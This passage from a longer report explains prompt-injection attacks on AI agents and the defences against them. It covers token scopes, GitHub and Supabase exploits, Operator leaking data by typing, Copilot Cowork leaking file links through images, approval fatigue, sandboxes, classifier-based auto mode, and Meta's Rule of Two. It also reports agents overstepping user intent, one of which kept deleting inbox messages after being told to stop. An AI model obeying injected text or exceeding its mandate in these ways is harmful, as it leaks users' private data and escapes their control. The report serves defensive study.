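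The email theft of 2023 required two plugins, but Willison noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server alone met all three of his conditions. A user could therefore be exposed without combining tools from different makers.

### How an agent gets its permissions

Suppose Leo, a developer, connects a coding agent to an MCP server over the internet. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the standard's login rules, the connection works roughly like this.

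1. The agent application contacts the server without a credential. The server refuses the request, tells the application where to find the login service, and should also name the scopes (permissions) that the request needs.
2. The application opens the login service in Leo's browser. He logs in there, so the application does not receive his password.
3. A consent screen shows which application wants access and what it wants to do, such as read files. Leo approves or declines.
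4. The login service gives the application a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token.
5. The application attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token has not expired, that it covers the requested action, and that the login service issued it for this particular server.
6. When the token expires, the application may be able to get a new one with a second credential, called a refresh token. Otherwise Leo has to log in again.

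Scopes limit what the agent can do, expiry limits how long a thief could use a copied token, and the last check in step 5 limits where the token works. As with Zapier in 2023, none of these measures lets the server distinguish requests caused by Leo from requests caused by a stranger's text.

Many GitHub users skip this process and paste a personal access token into a configuration file. Classic tokens use broad scopes, such as `repo`, which covers every repository the user can reach. With the newer fine-grained tokens, the user selects repositories and permissions one by one. Morrow said in April 2026 that many MCP users had stored tokens as plain text where their agents could reach them, and that these tokens were often long-lived and gave too much access. GitHub (2025) had added the browser login to its server the previous September, with short-lived credentials that renew automatically.

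### Forty repositories and three tokens

Leo has ten public repositories and thirty private ones. He asks his agent to go through the issues on a public one, and a stranger has left instructions for the agent in one of those issues. How much damage the instructions can do depends on what Leo's token allows the agent to do.

| Leo's token | Private repositories the agent can read | Can the agent publish on GitHub? | What the stranger could obtain |
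|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write, all forty | Thirty | Yes | Anything in the thirty, through GitHub alone |
| Read-only, all forty | Thirty | No | The same, if the agent has another way to send data out |
| Read and write, the one public repository | None | Yes, in that repository | Nothing from Leo's private repositories |

A read-only token would have stopped the demonstration at step 4, because the agent could not have opened the pull request. But the agent could still have read all thirty private repositories, and an attacker could have stolen their contents if another tool could send data out, as in the 2023 email theft. A read-only token also prevents the agent from proposing changes, which is one of the main reasons to connect it to GitHub.

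With the third token, the agent has no private GitHub data to leak, whatever other tools it has. It can still do harm in the public repository, for example by proposing bad code or closing valid bug reports.

Leo will want help with his private projects too. He could use one session that can write to public repositories but has no access to private ones, and another that can read private repositories but can't publish anything. The stranger's issue would then reach only the first session. This protects him better than one read-only token for everything, and still lets him publish where he needs to. The sessions must share no credentials or memory, because otherwise private data could turn up in the public session.

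The private session also needs to avoid strangers' text as far as possible. A narrow token doesn't ensure this, because tools for reading public repositories work whatever scopes the token has, according to GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering*. If Leo asks the private session to look up a public library, hostile text can get in. He would also have to keep that session away from web pages and other routes by which data could leave.

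It also matters whether Leo sets the limit on the server or on the token. GitHub's server has a read-only mode in which, according to GitHub's guide, the agent can read issues, pull requests and code but can't push changes. This mode doesn't change the token's permissions. If the token is in a plain text file and the agent can run commands on Leo's computer, a misled agent could read the token and contact GitHub directly, bypassing read-only mode. A token without write permission wouldn't let the agent publish either through the server or directly.

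### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository without requiring a separate token for each project. A program between the agent and its tools records the first repository the agent uses and blocks later calls to any other. In the demonstration, the agent used the public repository first, so the program would have blocked its attempt to read a private one. The program compares only repository owners and names, so the wording of an attack does not affect the result.

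Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but the rule is short enough for other developers to write themselves. They would have to decide how to treat a search across all of a user's repositories, because it has no single repository name to compare. The rule also covers only the calls its author lists. If Leo's agent can use a web tool in the same session, it can still send out the contents of the first private repository it opened.

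Legitimate work often involves several repositories. If Leo changes a library that five of his applications use, he may want the agent to update all five and check that they still work together. With one repository per session, he would need six sessions and have to carry information between them himself. A looser rule could let the agent read and change any number of private repositories, but block it from writing to a public one afterwards. That would also have stopped the pull request in the demonstration, with less disruption to Leo's work.

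### What GitHub changed

GitHub has added several protections since the demonstration, none of which limits a session to one repository.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the tool calls that agents make in public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials. The server blocks a call that contains one, but most users can override the block. The scan would not have kept the salary or the travel plans private, because neither looks like a credential. GitHub acknowledged that the feature does not stop leaks of other data.

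In December, GitHub (2025) started removing hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. The filter strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text concealed in code blocks. It is on by default and should stop attacks that hide instructions from human readers, but it does not remove instructions written in ordinary visible sentences.

The same release introduced a lockdown mode, unrelated to OpenAI's setting of the same name. In public repositories, it shows the agent only content from people with push access (permission to change the code directly). If Leo's agent requests an issue opened by someone without push access, the server returns an error. The server also leaves such people's comments out of discussions.

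Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration at step 3, but it would also have blocked the user's legitimate request, since people often look through open issues to see what outsiders have reported. It suits someone who works mainly with a known team, but a maintainer who wants help sorting bug reports from outsiders can't use it. Even within a known team, a trusted colleague may paste a customer's email into an issue, which would let outside text reach the agent. The mode also does not filter private repositories.

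In January, GitHub (2026) made the server hide tools that a user's classic token does not permit. This saves space in the model's input and prevents failed calls, but it adds little security, because GitHub would have rejected those calls anyway. For users who log in through the browser, the server instead requests a missing scope when a tool first needs it, so they can start with few permissions and add others later.

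Read-only mode and lockdown mode address the demonstration most directly, but both are off until users turn them on. Morrow reported that about 17% of users had chosen read-only mode and that most people kept the default settings. He accepted that the demonstration was a valid attack and said the conflict behind it was unresolved, because an agent needs access to information and the ability to act to be useful.

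### What the MCP rules require

The MCP specification covers tokens in more detail than OpenAI's plugin rules did. Suppose Leo also connects his agent to a small company's server that produces code statistics.

Leo's application must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and each server must reject tokens not issued for it. If the small company is dishonest and copies the token that Leo's application sends, GitHub's server will not accept it.

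The company's server may need data from GitHub to produce its statistics. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing Leo's token to GitHub and requires it to use a separate one. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding tokens would let a thief use one stolen token to access several services, and would make GitHub's records misleading because a request could appear to come from somebody other than the company's server.

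Developers have found this ban hard to follow. In November 2025, the developer peteski22 (2025) complained in *MCP's Identity Crisis* that the standard provided no common way to log in to the second service, so even official servers could not comply. Forwarding is also convenient. GitHub's January 2026 release let a company run one shared server that forwards employees' login tokens, so they don't each have to manage a personal access token. Whether this breaks the ban depends on which service issued the tokens and for whom, which GitHub's announcement does not specify.

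The specification also recommends that a server first request a small set of scopes that covers low-risk reading, and request others only when the agent attempts something that needs them. The November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added this step-by-step consent.

Two details weaken the recommendation. If a server does not name the scopes it needs, the application asks for every scope the server lists, on the grounds that a general-purpose application can't know which ones matter. And when an application requests another scope, it should request the old ones again so that earlier tasks keep working. Leo's permissions therefore tend to grow, and after a few months of varied work his token may be almost as broad as one that allowed everything from the start.

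Read access also carries a risk of data theft, so a minimal set of permissions should leave out private repositories. GitHub offers a scope limited to public repositories, which would have protected the user in the demonstration.

The revision of 28 July 2026 mostly tightened existing rules. Applications must now check which login service has answered them, if it identifies itself, and, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, they may not reuse their own credentials with a different login service. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, describes these changes as refinements without fundamentally new concepts. They protect against stolen or misdirected credentials, but would not have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, in which nobody stole a credential.

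The specification makes authorization optional, and its authorization rules don't cover servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the application. Those servers are supposed to take their credentials from the computer's settings, so most of the rules don't apply to a long-lived GitHub token on Leo's laptop.

### Atlassian, Supabase and browsing while signed out

In June 2025 Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack through Atlassian's MCP server, which connects agents to Jira and Confluence. An outsider submitted a support request with hidden instructions through a Jira product that many companies use for customer support. When a support engineer asked an AI assistant to deal with the request, the assistant used the engineer's permissions to read internal information that the outsider could not access, and put it in a reply that the outsider could see.

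Supabase, which hosts databases for developers, had a more serious identity problem. Its databases can apply row-level security, rules that determine which records each user may see. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack in which a developer's coding agent was connected to the database with a service credential that bypasses these rules. A customer submitted a support message instructing the agent to read a table of secret credentials and copy it into the support conversation. When the developer asked to see recent messages, the agent followed the instructions, and the customer could then read the table.

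The database's rules would have stopped the company's own support staff from opening that table, but they had no effect on the agent. Supabase recommends using read-only mode, limiting the agent to one project, and keeping it away from databases with real customers' data. Read-only mode would have prevented the agent from writing the secrets into the conversation, but not from reading them.

Browser agents can avoid using the user's identity. OpenAI's Atlas browser launched in October 2025 with an option to run the agent signed out of the user's accounts. Without the user's login cookies, a misled agent sees only what any visitor sees and can't read mail or place orders as that user. It can still reveal what the user wrote in the request or what the assistant remembers from earlier conversations.

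| Product | Whose permissions the agent had | A narrower choice | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | The user's, for all repositories | A token for the repository in question | Work across several repositories |
| Atlassian's MCP server | The support engineer's | Access to one customer's requests only | Looking up how colleagues solved similar cases |
| Supabase's MCP server | A service credential exempt from per-user rules | A database login that the rules apply to | Repairs that involve many users' records |
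| Atlas, signed out | Nobody's | None needed for public pages | Everything that requires an account, such as mail or bookings |

Signed-out browsing is the easiest of these to use, because the user does not have to understand scopes or tokens. It works well for tasks such as comparing washing machines or finding a museum's opening hours. It does not help a developer whose agent has to work on private code.

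### Separate identities for agents

In most of these cases, the service could not tell the agent from the person. If an agent had its own identity, GitHub could apply a rule such as "agents may not publish anything from this account" without restricting Leo. Leo could also cancel the agent's access without affecting his own, and the records would show which of them made each change.

GitHub already lets a company install a GitHub App, a program with its own identity, and choose what it may do. The app's tokens then carry its permissions instead of an employee's. But an agent with its own broad permissions can repeat Supabase's problem. A safer service would allow an action only if both the agent and the person it is working for have permission to do it.

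That requires a token to identify both of them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the OAuth login standards that MCP uses, published a format for this in 2020. Its Token Exchange standard allows a token to name both the user and the program acting for them. The service that receives the token still has to decide what that program may do for that user.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how companies should apply such standards to agents. Its February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it works for, and record what it does. The project would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that a service can consider their origin before allowing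 an action.

Tracking the origin of data would do more against prompt injection than a separate identity alone. With a separate identity, GitHub can tell that Leo's agent made a request. If GitHub also had a record of the agent's inputs, it could see that the agent had just read a stranger's issue and refuse to let it open private repositories. NVIDIA's advice to use the lowest privileges of anyone whose text has reached the model depends on the same information.

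The NIST draft contains more questions than answers, including how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the agency received more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November 2026. The draft limits the first phase to agents inside companies, so it would not directly help an individual developer like Leo.

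### Why people grant broad access

Narrow permissions take work to maintain. In the instructions for its MCP server, GitHub recommends granting tokens only the minimum scopes, using separate tokens for different projects, and replacing tokens regularly. If Leo made a token for each of his forty repositories and replaced every one after ninety days, he would create about 160 tokens a year. He would also have to give the agent the right token for each task.

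Some tasks will still fail. With a fine-grained token, GitHub's server shows the agent every tool, including those the token does not allow, so the agent finds out that a tool is not allowed only when GitHub returns an error. Requests for additional scopes avoid this if Leo is available to approve them. If he has left the agent working overnight, the task stops at the first missing permission.

Each permission prompt interrupts the user, which is a reason to grant more permissions at the start. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls it a common mistake to bundle unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. It also warns that people decline consent screens that list too many permissions, and advises servers to request related scopes together so that users don't have to approve them one at a time. Server developers therefore have to balance the length of each permission list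 against the number of interruptions.

Companies can remove many of these consent screens by deciding centrally which servers their staff can use. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Auth lets them do this through their login system, and the OAuth specialist Aaron Parecki (2026) reported in July that Claude and the login company Okta were running a beta programme for it. Employees log in less often, and an administrator can withdraw access from everyone at once. But if the administrator grants too much access, every employee's agent gets it, and employees see no consent screen where they might notice the mistake.

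For people who manage their own access, better defaults would probably help more than further advice. GitHub could give each new connection access to one repository and have users add others as needed, much as its server already does with scopes. Leo would see more prompts in his first week. After that, he would mostly see them when the agent tried to open a repository it had never used, which is when a prompt is most likely to reveal an attack.

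## Browser and coding agents: asking the user before sensitive actions

Even with narrow permissions, an agent can do some things its user would not want. Leo's agent needs write access to a repository to propose changes, and if misled, it can use that access to propose bad ones. The application can ask the user before allowing such actions. Browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, and coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer, have both relied on these requests. The requests help only if they cover the right actions and the user reads them.

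### What an approval step needs

The application has to enforce the approval, because a model told to ask first can still skip the question if it is misled, as ChatGPT did in the plugin attack of 2023. A model can also skip it without any attacker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. In a sound design, ordinary program code blocks the action until the user clicks a button that the model cannot press.

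The user also needs to see the exact data, the recipient and the effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard this can be. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are what the user expected, so only someone who knew where the file's contents came from would see the problem.

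Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original restriction next to the exact action, with one sentence describing the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. The application should take this information from its own records, because a misled model may describe its work falsely. It should also check again if any detail changes after the user approves.

Coding agents often ask the user to approve a command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Uninformative requests were a factor in 31 of the 290 user reports that the paper analyses.

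The timing of the consent prompt also matters. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let code run before the user had agreed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the simplest case. If a programmer downloaded a stranger's project to review it, and the project's settings file contained a command, Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the command before asking "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic fixed this by leaving such files unread until the user accepts.

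### Operator: typing instead of submitting

Data can't be taken back once someone has received it, so an approval step has to detect every action that sends data, including those that don't look like sending.

Operator was a browser agent that OpenAI offered as a research preview in early 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among its safeguards. Johann Rehberger tested the prompts in February 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, Operator usually asked before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing text.

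A web page can send text to its server while someone is still typing, as many search boxes do to offer suggestions. Rehberger built a page that did this and placed instructions in a public GitHub issue. When Operator read the issue, it opened a website where the user was logged in, copied the user's private email address and typed it into Rehberger's page, which sent him the address without Operator pressing a button. He used the same method to obtain a home address and phone number from a travel site.

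OpenAI had required approval mainly for submitting forms, but typing into this page also sent the data to the site. A broader rule would require the agent to ask the user before it moves private data from one site to another, whether by typing, pasting or uploading it.

The confirmations were also inconsistent. On Rehberger's first attempt, Operator changed his GitHub status without asking, though he could never reproduce this. Some dialogs described exactly what was about to happen, but most only warned that a website might contain conflicting instructions. Dialogs sometimes took 20 seconds or more to appear, so he suspected that further checks were running in the background. A model was probably deciding when to ask. If so, the safeguard had the same weakness as other defences that depend on a model's judgement.

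Rehberger sent OpenAI his demonstrations about three weeks before he published. They worked for roughly two more weeks and then stopped, and OpenAI did not say what it had changed. OpenAI has since described two controls for ChatGPT's later browser agent. The agent asks before steps such as completing a purchase, and on sensitive sites a "Watch Mode" pauses it whenever the user leaves the tab. Watch Mode lets the user see typing as well as clicking, but a user who has to watch every step saves little time by delegating.

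By March 2026 OpenAI was describing the danger of prompt injection in terms of its effects. OpenAI said an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. Its warnings about unverified links follow this approach.

### Copilot Cowork: messages to the user's own inbox

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sends emails, posts in Teams, schedules meetings and edits files. Before a sensitive action, it shows a preview and waits for the user to approve or cancel. Microsoft's *Application card* calls this approval system Cowork's primary safety mechanism.

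Cowork did not ask for approval before sending messages to its own user, and users could not change that. The exception looks reasonable, since nobody else receives such a message and asking for approval would seem pointless.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) shows how a message that an agent sends to its own user can leak data. The user had uploaded a skill (a file of instructions) containing a few lines from an attacker. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork sent the user a Teams message with images from an outside server. The image addresses contained download links to the user's files that anyone could use without logging in. Teams loaded the images when the user opened the message, and the attacker could then download the files.

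The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Cowork's record of the task showed that it had posted a message but not what the message contained. Users can also schedule a weekly review to run automatically, with nobody present to notice anything odd.

The exemption depended on who would receive the message, but the data leaked when Teams displayed it. Requiring approval might not have prevented this. A preview of the message might have looked like an ordinary recap, and the preview could have leaked the links if it loaded the images. Blocking outside images in messages that an agent writes would be more reliable and would inconvenience the user very little.

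PromptArmor described the problem as a risk of the product's design and reported no change by Microsoft to the approval rule. It advised administrators to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links. People can then open files on those sites only in a browser, and can't print them, sync them or use them in the Word and Excel apps.

### Approving each action, each session or each category

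An application can ask about every action, or let one decision cover several.

| The user decides | How it works | What a misled agent could exploit | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | The application shows the action and waits | Inattention | The most interruptions |
| Once per session | The application permits similar actions until the conversation ends | An approval given before the agent read hostile text | One request for each kind of action |
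| Once per category | Standing rules allow, forbid or require a question for spending, sending, deleting and so on | An action that the application has put in the wrong category | Setting up rules, some of which won't fit later cases |

Cowork offers the first two. According to Microsoft, the user can approve an action once, approve all pending actions together, or choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation. Suppose Ana used an assistant with this option, approved an email to a colleague and chose not to be asked again. If the assistant then read the stranger's message, it might be able to email her appointment day to the stranger without asking her again. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises companies to prohibit the option for sending, posting, scheduling, and changing or deleting files.

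An agent could instead reuse Ana's approval only for the colleague she had approved. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only within set bounds. It let 41.9% of tool calls through without a new question, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to the usual choice between "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Sixteen people are too few to show that ConLeash is safer, but 13 of them admitted that they normally used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests.

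In a larger experiment, Yan compared approving each action with setting standing rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group decided on every action, and a second set rules for four categories beforehand. In the third group, a model approved some actions and referred the others to the participant.

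| Method | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules by category | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The standing rules protected people least, mainly because participants avoided making firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the application asked about. People who decided on every action approved only 40% of the same seven unrequested actions. Participants who had written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't confirm this.

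Yan's results warrant some caution. Assignment was not fully random, because the later recruits all went into the standing-rules group. The agent also overstepped on its own initiative, without an attacker, and participants may have welcomed some of the extra help. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

### How carefully people read approval requests

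For a long time, Claude Code asked users before it changed files or ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Careful users would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently do object when a question is about something they understand and care about.

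Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them, and people may well be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check. But the fall from 17% to 5% fits what other researchers call consent fatigue or approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them.

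The problem is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens Android phones showed when they installed an app. Phone users saw only one screen per app, while a coding agent can produce dozens of requests in an afternoon.

Better approval requests seem to help. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups and asked each person to judge twelve agent actions, six of which broke the user's instructions.

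| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

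Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the last version over the plain log could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Even the best version let through about a quarter of the unsafe actions and took twice as long as a short description. In ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare, people would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

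Users may also not suspect that anything is wrong. In an experiment with 303 people, reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because people took them as a sign that somebody was looking after safety. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check.

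Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a defect, and many had run only generic checks that could not have revealed it.

### What happens when an attacker can ask repeatedly

A single approval can be enough for an attacker. Suppose Leo approves a harmful request 30% of the time, and a misled agent makes five such requests. If his decisions are independent, the chance that he refuses all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that he approves at least one is about 83%.

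A better dialog greatly reduces the chance that a user approves a single malicious request, but it helps much less against five. By the same calculation, with the approval rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, at least one of five requests would succeed about 98% of the time with a short description and about 75% of the time with the best version.

A user's decisions are not independent of each other. If three users in ten approve everything and the other seven refuse everything harmful, the average approval rate is still 30%, but five requests fool no more people than one request would. A person who spots one strange request is also likely to look harder at the next. An application can therefore pause the agent after a refusal and show the user what the agent had read just before, so that an attacker doesn't get four more attempts.

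### Asking less often

The simplest response to consent fatigue is to ask the user only before actions with serious consequences. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, which suggests two criteria for deciding when to ask. For example, an agent could edit a draft freely but ask before sending it.

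Fixed limits can replace some requests for the user's approval. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who may grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its systems cap the size of a refund. A shopping agent could be allowed to spend up to a small sum without asking, and an attacker who misled it could steal no more than that.

Asking only before sensitive actions depends on somebody deciding in advance which actions are harmless. OpenAI's safeguards in Operator rarely treated typing as sensitive, and Microsoft exempted messages to oneself from approval in Cowork. Software can sort actions into categories, but Yan's classifier, which read only the tools' descriptions, would have let through 14% of the tools that a user had forbidden.

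Showing people fewer approval requests may not make them more careful. When a model screened the requests in Yan's experiment, participants saw 10 instead of 18 but still approved 46% of the actions they had not asked for. But a day of 18 actions is short, and the benefit might appear only over the hundreds of requests that programmers see.

Asking the user to approve a whole plan is a promising compromise, given how often Claude Code's users reject plans. But the user approves the plan before the agent reads any hostile text, so the approval protects the user only if the application then keeps the agent to the plan.

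Users who get too many approval requests often turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests disabled. Requiring approval for every action may therefore lead many users to disable the requests entirely.

### Confining the agent

If an agent can't do serious damage, the application needs to ask the user about fewer actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. Commands inside it can change files only in permitted folders and contact only approved servers. The application asks the user for permission only when Claude tries to go beyond these limits.

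Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission requests in its own internal use. The figure measures interruptions, not prevented attacks, and Anthropic's engineers may work differently from its customers. But the remaining requests are more informative, because each one means the agent is trying to act outside its usual area.

Confining an agent can protect users who approve or even request a harmful action. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made task for Claude Code, presented as an ordinary favour between colleagues. One of its steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter had nothing unusual to detect, and an employee who has just pasted in a task is likely to approve its steps. A sandbox without access to the credentials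 or the server would have stopped the theft.

Isolating the agent also suits people who can't judge technical requests. Anthropic considered it reasonable to ask programmers about shell commands, but not the office workers who use Claude Cowork, so Cowork runs in a virtual machine.

However, a sandbox has to permit some actions, and attackers can use whatever it permits, as they did when Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account through an approved domain. A misled agent can also damage the files in its own folder. Whenever a task needs another folder or server, the agent has to ask the user again, or somebody has to widen the limits. Companies also complain that their security software can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine.

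### Letting a second model screen requests

Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code replaces most requests with a check by another model. The original design worked as follows.

1. Reading files and editing files inside the project needed no check, since programmers can review and reverse such edits.
2. For other actions, a classifier gave a quick yes or no. Anthropic tuned this step to block too much rather than too little.
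3. If the quick answer was to block, the classifier considered the action again at more length and made the final decision.
4. Claude looked for a safer way to continue after a block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it had to stop and turn to the user.

The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages and files the agent had read. Hostile text in a web page therefore could not reach the classifier directly, although a misled agent might still copy some of it into a command.

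In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could easily be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

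Anthropic later ran the classifier on the dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers. The classifier blocked 89% of them, while the testers had blocked 13.6%. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, so this second model stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise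 have worked.

As with filters, an attacker can keep rewording an attack until the screening model misjudges it. The Trajectory Labs attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so the test did not measure how well attacks adapted to the newer models would work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users may also dislike letting a model decide for them. All 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* preferred ConLeash's answer to a model's when the two disagreed.

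A screening model can also refer doubtful actions to the user instead of blocking them, but safety then depends on the user's judgment again. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Anthropic's classifier therefore has a category for data theft that it should never approve. A user who wants such an action has to run it personally or leave auto mode.

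### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Developers can also avoid the combinations of abilities that make approval necessary. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, lists three properties and recommends that an agent have no more than two of them in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

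The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property covers changes such as deleting files as well as sending data out. If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

Under the rule, Ana's email assistant could work in one of three ways. It could read mail only from people she trusts. It could read everything but have no access to private data, which would make it nearly useless to her. Or it could read everything, but send messages only to trusted recipients or after she has checked the draft. An agent can also change its combination during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web and then open private files, as long as the application permanently cuts off its outside communication before it opens them.

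The rule is easy to apply when designing a product, and it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But many of the most useful assistants need all three properties, and the rule then relies on human approval. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm a warning, and that approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. It hopes that other AI systems will eventually take over some of these checks.

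An agent with only two of the properties can also cause harm. One that reads strangers' text and can post publicly could send spam without access to private data, and one that cannot act could still give its user a falsified summary. Meta lists spam and misinformation among the problems that its rule does not solve.

Trust in a sender is another weak point, as it was with GitHub's lockdown mode, because a colleague can forward a stranger's message. For its example of a coding agent with access to internal systems, Meta proposes filtering everything the agent reads by author. An email assistant would likewise need to check who wrote any forwarded text as well as who sent the message.
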